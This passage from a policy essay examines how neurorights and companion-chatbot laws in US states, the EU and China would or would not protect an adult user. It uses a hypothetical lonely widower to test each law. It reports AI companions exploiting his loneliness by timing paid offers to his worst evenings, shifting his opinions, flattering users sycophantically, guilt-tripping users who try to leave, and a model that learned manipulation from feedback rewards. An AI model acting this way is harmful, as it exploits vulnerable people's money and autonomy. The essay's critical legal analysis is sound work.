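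Colorado's regulations are stricter about health, and a company generally needs consent to infer that someone has a mental health condition. The company would probably need Martin's permission for its system to label him "depressed", but might not need it for "lonely", because loneliness isn't a diagnosis. A company could therefore avoid the rule by choosing its labels carefully. These laws mainly control who may hold Martin's data and for what purpose. They do little to limit persuasion inside the app once the company has disclosed that it personalises replies.

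### What Vermont's legislators removed

Vermont came closer to regulating influence on the mind. Its governor signed the General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), known as Act 101, on 18 May. As introduced, the bill would have barred makers of brain-computer interfaces from letting anyone use the devices to bypass a person's conscious decisions without that person's specific written consent. They would have had to consent to each category of action separately and could have withdrawn consent at any time. Consent obtained by bypassing conscious decisions wouldn't have counted. The penalty would have been up to $10,000 for each violation.

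In the version that the House passed, the Vermont General Assembly removed that ban, along with the definitions, the rules on neural data and the penalties. Act 101 simply recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. Legislators replaced cognitive liberty, which was in the original list, with a right against discrimination in neurotechnology.

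One of the remaining rights, to "change an individual's decision regarding neurotechnology" and determine the means of changing it, is almost unintelligible. The wording resembles Bublitz's account of cognitive liberty, which, as Ienca and Andorno report it, includes the liberty to change one's mind and to choose the means. The drafters seem to have turned changing one's mind into changing a decision about neurotechnology.

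Even the original ban wouldn't have helped Martin, because it covered only electrical or optical stimulation from a device that lets people control a computer with brain activity alone. Act 101's phrase "manipulation of an individual's brain activity" is broad enough to include a companion, but it would also include a song that makes someone sad. The act neither defines the phrase nor sets a penalty, so a court has little basis for applying or enforcing it. The state's AI advisory council must recommend definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027.

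The part of the bill that mattered most for AI companions concerned mental health chatbots rather than neurorights. It defined these to include any chatbot that a reasonable person would believe could help manage a mental health condition. It would have barred their suppliers from using what a person typed to choose which products to advertise or to tailor an advertisement to that person. The House removed this part too.

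It also had a gap, because suppliers could still have used a person's messages to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. If the paid extras counted as part of Martin's companion, offering them on his worst evenings might have been legal.

### UNESCO, the OECD and Europe

International bodies have defined the problem more broadly than American states have, but with less legal force. In November 2025 UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), asking member states to put the principles into effect through laws or other measures. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) points out that the recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions. The recommendation also relies heavily on informed consent, which may not be enough when a technology is used to infer mental states that people can't fully understand or control.

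UNESCO recognises what it calls indirect neural data. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) lists eye tracking, heart rate monitoring and analysis of facial expressions as sources of such data. UNESCO's category is broader than Montana's law, which excludes pupil dilation. But all of these examples are measurements of the body, and Martin's companion measures only his words and when he writes them.

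The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a narrower definition, which Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues quote. It covers data about the structure or functioning of an identifiable person's brain. The UN's Human Rights Council passed a resolution on neurotechnology and human rights in 2022. By 2024, according to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, neither UN human rights experts nor the European Parliament's research service saw an evident need for new rights.

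*Governing neuro-AI*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement of 8 September 2026, covers systems that combine AI with neurotechnology. In it, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, compares the potential of these systems to that of large language models, which shape their users' thoughts, emotions and preferences. The group wants governments to consider the whole infrastructure, including models, cloud services and business practices, not only individual devices and data protection.

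The group says neuro-AI differs from conventional digital systems because it can potentially infer hidden mental states, adapt to a person, personalise its influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. Martin's companion did all four using only text, but it falls outside the group's definition of neuro-AI because it has no neurotechnology. If these abilities are the reason for concern, the definition excludes a product that already has them and includes headsets that may not have them for years.

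Europe's existing law does better, because its definition of personal data doesn't depend on where the information came from. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues note that the EU's highest court counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. "Martin is lonely" is therefore his personal data whether a headset or a chatbot produced it. The company needs a legal basis to use it, and he can object to some kinds of profiling. Italy's data protection authority used this law against Replika in 2023.

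According to the Spanish government's futuros.gob.es, Europeans have generally adapted existing law instead of creating new rights. Exceptions include a 2025 proposal in the Spanish region of Cantabria to explicitly protect brain data. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques.

### Whether the brain is the right thing to protect

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, privacy scholar Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. Solove criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, but considers it a larger problem that companies can learn a great deal about people's minds from other data, which AI makes easier. Adding more kinds of data to the list of sensitive ones won't solve this if almost anything can reveal a mental state, and a special category that covered all data would no longer single anything out. Solove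 concludes that lawmakers need to rethink how they regulate personal data altogether.

One alternative is to regulate neural data by how it is used instead of where it comes from. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief on Girardi's side, argues for this in The Transmitter. Muñoz is mainly concerned about neuroscientists, who share recordings across states with conflicting definitions. A use-based rule could let them share recordings while restricting an insurer that wanted the same recordings to set prices.

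A rule about how inferences are used would also suit AI companions. If the law banned any inference of loneliness, Martin's companion couldn't suggest that he join a walking group. A rule about use could allow that suggestion but forbid the company from timing its sales pitches to his mood.

Critics of neurorights reach a similar position for different reasons. Belisario and colleagues argue that Chileans already had rights to privacy, psychological integrity and freedom of conscience. They say a machine that reads thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy without changing what that right means, much as a new weapon threatens the right to life. They would have judges apply existing rights to any new technology. They also cite Pablo López Silva's objection that rights belong to a whole person, and that laws about brains treat an organ as if it felt and chose.

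Ienca and Andorno anticipated the objection that new rights weaken old ones. They accept that a new human right should protect something important from a serious threat, add to existing law and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. They believe their proposals meet all three requirements, and they arguably meet the first two. Vermont's list is far too imprecise to meet the third, and Chile's legislators gave up on Yuste's five rights partly because they couldn't define the terms.

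For AI companions, the critics have the stronger case. A right based on neural signals doesn't cover a system that works through language, however dangerous that system is. A general right to psychological integrity could be argued in Martin's favour, but general rights are slow to enforce, because somebody has to sue and a court has to decide what integrity means. Specific legislation would still be necessary, and it would have to identify what the company did wrong.

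### Enforcing mental integrity against an AI

One of Ienca and Andorno's three conditions for violating the right to mental integrity concerns neural signalling. If that condition is removed, it needs a replacement. Deleting it alone would be simplest, but the right would then forbid any unauthorised influence that caused psychological harm, including a friend's honest but hurtful remark about someone's drinking.

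One possible test is whether a company exploits a user's weakness. The company would violate his neurorights if its system used signs of his distress or loneliness to get money from him without his knowledge. Ordinary persuasion would still be allowed. An AI companion could recommend a book, disagree with a user about religion or talk him out of a bad purchase. It could also sell him extras, provided it offered them to him the same way it did to everyone else.

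An inspector could check this without reading anyone's private conversations. She could set up several hundred test accounts, write as a lonely person on half of them and as a contented person on the rest, and ask the same questions from every account. If the lonely accounts received many more offers, the company would have to explain why. Only offers that earned the company money would count, so a suggestion to join a walking group wouldn't.

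Such a test would also avoid a weakness in laws about stored data. A language model can respond to Martin's loneliness without a file that labels him as lonely, because the conversation itself can affect its next reply. If training had taught the model to exploit lonely people, a rule against recording the inference that Martin is lonely wouldn't cover this behavior, but the test accounts could reveal it.

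Free speech law is a serious obstacle in the United States. Yaeger (2026) lists constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges to neural privacy regulation. In a related case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records to tailor sales pitches, because the law singled out marketing and particular speakers. A ban on using data about loneliness to sell things would probably face the same challenge. It would be easier to defend if it covered only misleading or hidden sales tactics, since the government has more freedom to regulate deceptive advertising.

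Martin's opinion about the tax is much harder to protect. Campaigners have always tailored their arguments to their audience, and a regulator that decided which political arguments exploited lonely people would have a dangerous power. A safer rule would require the AI companion to disclose whether anyone had paid for it to favour one side, as many states already require for political advertisements. If nobody had paid and its arguments were honest, Martin would have no more claim against the company than against a neighbour who made the same arguments.

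## Laws on companion chatbots and manipulative AI

The European Union already bans some manipulative AI, and since late 2025 New York, California, China and others have introduced rules specifically for AI companions. Most of these laws do very little for someone like Martin, the widower whose companion sold him extras on his worst evenings. He is an adult who knows he is talking to a machine and has never mentioned suicide.

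### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A regulator has to establish a prohibited technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The EU AI Act's ban applies only to techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which don't bind the courts, include in the ban systems that learn manipulative techniques because human feedback rewarded them. The small model in the simulations by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate that way.

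A technique distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Damage to physical health, mental health or finances can count if it is serious enough.

Another ban in the same article covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The regulator does not have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique, but still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The European Commission says that loneliness alone does not count as a vulnerability under this ban, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still breach the ban on manipulation. Martin could rely on the exploitation ban only if his age made him vulnerable.

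A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator seems to have published a decision applying either ban to an AI companion, so for now their reach can only be judged from their wording. The Act's preamble says that brain–machine interfaces could make manipulation easier. It also says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, so a doctor who treats a consenting patient with a brain stimulator is unlikely to breach them.

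### Applying the ban to six months of conversation

Because the ban applies to AI systems, a regulator could examine all six months of Martin's conversations even if every message looked harmless. The preamble's discussion of exploitation also includes harm that accumulates over time. A company couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that the influence was gradual.

Timing sales pitches to Martin's bad evenings without telling him is probably a manipulative technique. It is harder to show that the timing changed his decisions, because nobody knows what he would have bought otherwise. A regulator could address this with a randomised comparison of timed and untimed offers.

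The main obstacle is the requirement to show significant harm. Suppose Martin spent €20 a month on extras for six months, or €120 in all. That loss is annoying but hardly significant. If a million users each lost that much, the total would be €120 million, but it is unclear whether a regulator could add those losses together. The Act mentions harm to groups, which gives the regulator an argument for doing so.

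Martin's new opinion about the tax doesn't count as distorted behaviour until he acts on it, and voting for a tax isn't a harm in the Act's sense. His attachment to the companion could count if it led him to drop his friends and he became depressed. But the regulator would have to show that manipulation caused this, since he might have preferred the companion to his friends anyway. The ban can therefore apply to slow influence, but only when it causes serious harm or is likely to.

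### New York and California's first law

New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A companion that never asked such questions might fall outside the law. ChatGPT might too, because the law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

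Covered companies have two duties, whatever the user's age. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, although one opening notice a day is enough, and at least every three hours in a long conversation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

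The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. It exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that also keeps people company is more likely to be covered than under New York's law.

California requires companies to tell adults that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Companies may not offer a companion chatbot unless they publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind that user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

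From July 2027, companies must file an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of times they referred users to crisis services. Under the statute, the report "shall include only" the listed information, so the state couldn't use it to ask about dependence.

An injured user can sue under the California law for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Martin would have no claim, because neither state forbids anything his companion did.

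### Adam's Law

California has since gone much further for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a new chatbot law, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It removes the 2025 rules for minors, and most of its own rules start in July 2027. The old rules seem to lapse in January 2027, which would leave a six-month gap.

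According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company must carry out a written risk assessment before it releases or substantially modifies a companion chatbot that children can use. It must look for risks such as severe and foreseeable psychological harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce those it finds. Independent auditors must check existing companions by January 2029 and every two years after that. They must also check any substantial modification that the company's assessment links to a higher risk. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

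No other American companion law comes closer than this one to the review that implants go through before sale. But the company does the assessment itself, and no agency has to approve the release. The company also has to recognise when an update is a substantial modification, which the law defines as one that "materially changes its functionality or performance". OpenAI considered its sycophantic update of April 2025 too subtle to announce, so it might not have thought that update needed an assessment.

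By default, children will get at most one hour per session with a companion and two hours a day. Notifications and memory of earlier conversations will be off, with some leeway from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of them, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering them more than the context warrants.

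Lecher says that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text is weaker because it lets the company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead if the threat is credible and imminent.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and parents can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

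Adults get the children's protections only if a company doesn't determine its users' ages. The company must then give nearly all of those protections, including time limits, to everyone. Most companies will presumably prefer to check ages.

### Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques

Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), and its companion rules start on 1 January 2027. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is unusually specific about manipulation. A company must take measures to stop its companion from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. This resembles the behavior De Freitas and colleagues found when they said goodbye to companion apps. The measures must also address excessive praise, isolating the minor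 from family and friends, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

One weakness is that the technique must be "intended to extend interaction", so a company could argue that nobody intended what its model had learned from user ratings. The EU wrote its ban to avoid that argument. The larger weakness is that all these protections end when the user turns 18. The list doesn't cover a chatbot that guilt-trips a 19-year-old who wants to log off, although the experiments on such goodbyes used adults.

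For adults, the act requires a notice when they might mistake the companion for a person, bans the companion from claiming to be human, and requires a protocol covering suicide, self-harm and imminent violence. Another part of the act, in force since October 2026, requires companies to tell people before they subscribe to an AI service whether the company may later reduce or remove its features. Under this rule, Replika's subscribers would have known from the start that the company could change their companions, but not that it was about to do so.

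Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce these rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia among the other states writing rules for chatbots that can sustain a relationship.

### Bans on AI therapy

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have also restricted AI therapy, after Illinois and Nevada passed similar measures in 2025. Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027, and the other four new laws are already in force. Tennessee's is the mildest and only prohibits presenting AI systems as qualified mental health professionals.

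Vermont's ban, Act 156, took effect on 17 June 2026. *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) bars companies from offering mental health services to the public unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools if they review and approve the services. The act also allows FDA-authorised software if a professional prescribes or recommends it. Both the attorney general and private individuals can take violators to court.

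The act's examples of therapeutic communication include "reassurance or empathy in response to emotional or psychological distress", which could describe much of what an AI companion writes. But the act covers such communication only if it is intended to diagnose, treat or support recovery from a mental health problem, or to give clinical advice about one. A company that promises friendship can therefore avoid the ban, much as it avoids the FDA's definition of a device.

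It is reasonable to want a licensed person to be responsible for treatment. But these bans mostly affect companies that admit their chatbots are meant to help ill people, and those companies have more reason than others to test whether the chatbots do help. If their products disappear, some of their users will switch to companion chatbots that the makers haven't tested.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

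China has tried to regulate users' emotional attachment to AI. Five government bodies published rules for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and the rules took effect on 15 July. An article in Just Security contrasts them with American state laws, which focus on protecting children and preventing suicide. It recommends that the United States treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age, ideally in federal law.

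The December 2025 draft told companies not to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a design goal. It would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft left unclear whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. Article 10 of the final rules also sets design requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*.

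The removal of custom characters from Doubao and Qwen was not an encouraging start. When a company can't tell how much attachment is too much, removing the product is safer than keeping it. It is too early to know whether Chinese users have become less dependent on AI or have just moved to other apps.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the work on the rules, is also the country's internet censor. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists national security among the aims of the rules. When deciding what counts as psychological control, the agency could easily include opinions it finds unwelcome.

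### Consumer and data protection agencies

Older laws may help Martin more than the new ones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency said that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the €120 losses that might be too small for the EU's ban could be enough for the FTC. But it also said that emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so it could more easily pursue the company over Martin's spending than over his attachment.

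In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how their companion chatbots affect users, especially children. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The orders were part of a study, and the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

American attorneys general have suggested using consumer law more broadly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of Adam's Law for California legislators, quotes a letter from 42 of them to AI developers. They called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's choices. If courts agreed, existing rules against dark patterns could protect adults without a new companion law. They might well not, because lawyers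 have mostly used the term for designs like hidden cancel buttons, and a flattering reply is also speech.

In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, two years after its order against the app. The authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data, had explained that use badly and had no effective age checks. The fine did not depend on whether users had grown attached to their companions.

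### What is left for adults

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it offers an adult like Martin |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | In force | Protection if manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| New York | In force | Notices that the companion isn't human, and a self-harm protocol |
| California, 2025 law | In force, with reports from July 2027 | A notice if he might be misled, a self-harm protocol and a right to sue |
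| California, Adam's Law | Mostly from July 2027 | Children's protections, if the company doesn't determine ages |
| Connecticut | From January 2027 | Notices, and a protocol for self-harm and violence |
| Vermont, Act 156 | In force | Protection from unlicensed AI therapy, but not from a friend |
| China | In force | Limits on products that induce dependence |

Only the EU and China have rules that could apply to a slow change in an adult, and neither covers a gradual change of belief or preference on its own. Lawmakers chose easier targets because a notice costs little and is simple to check, few people object to protecting children, and a death is a harm everyone recognises. But a notice may not help Martin, who already knows that his companion is a machine. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who also knew this still grew attached.

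### Cognitive integrity as a standard

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes making cognitive integrity a standard for governing technology. Under this standard, regulators would examine how a product affects people's capacity to think and decide for themselves, even if it has no electrode, makes no medical claim and has no users under 18. Its main attraction is that it would cover Martin.

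One objection to a legal test of cognitive integrity is that nobody could tell what it required. California's legislators ran into this problem while drafting Adam's Law. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 would have restricted "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined these as replies that validate a user to keep her engaged, or that have that effect, to an extent likely to substantially impair her autonomy, decision-making or choice. This definition is close to a test of cognitive integrity, and a developer could not tell from it whether a chatbot may praise a child's poem.

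The enacted law refers instead to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is easier to apply, but it covers only what a chatbot says, not the effect on the user. A companion that never praised anyone but agreed with every suspicion a user had about her friends would comply with that clause. The vagueness objection is a good reason not to fine companies for violating "cognitive integrity" as such. It is a weaker reason not to use the idea when deciding what companies should measure, because a measurement can be precise even when the idea behind it isn't.

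The charge of paternalism is more serious. Martin likes his evenings with the companion, and if an official told him they were bad for his ability to think, he could reasonably answer that his evenings are his own business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related complaint about a California social media law that Newsom signed the same day as Adam's Law. Lecher reports that the group thought the law defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would effectively ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from essential information. An equally broad rule for adults would be harder to justify, since adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves.

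The strength of the charge depends on whom a rule restrains. A two-hour daily limit would override Martin's choice about his own time. A rule against timing sales pitches to his worst evenings would restrain only the company, and he probably wouldn't want those pitches anyway. Restrictions on warmth or flattery are harder to justify because some adults knowingly choose a companion that provides both. For those adults, a regulator would have a better case for requiring the company to measure and disclose the effects than for forbidding the product.
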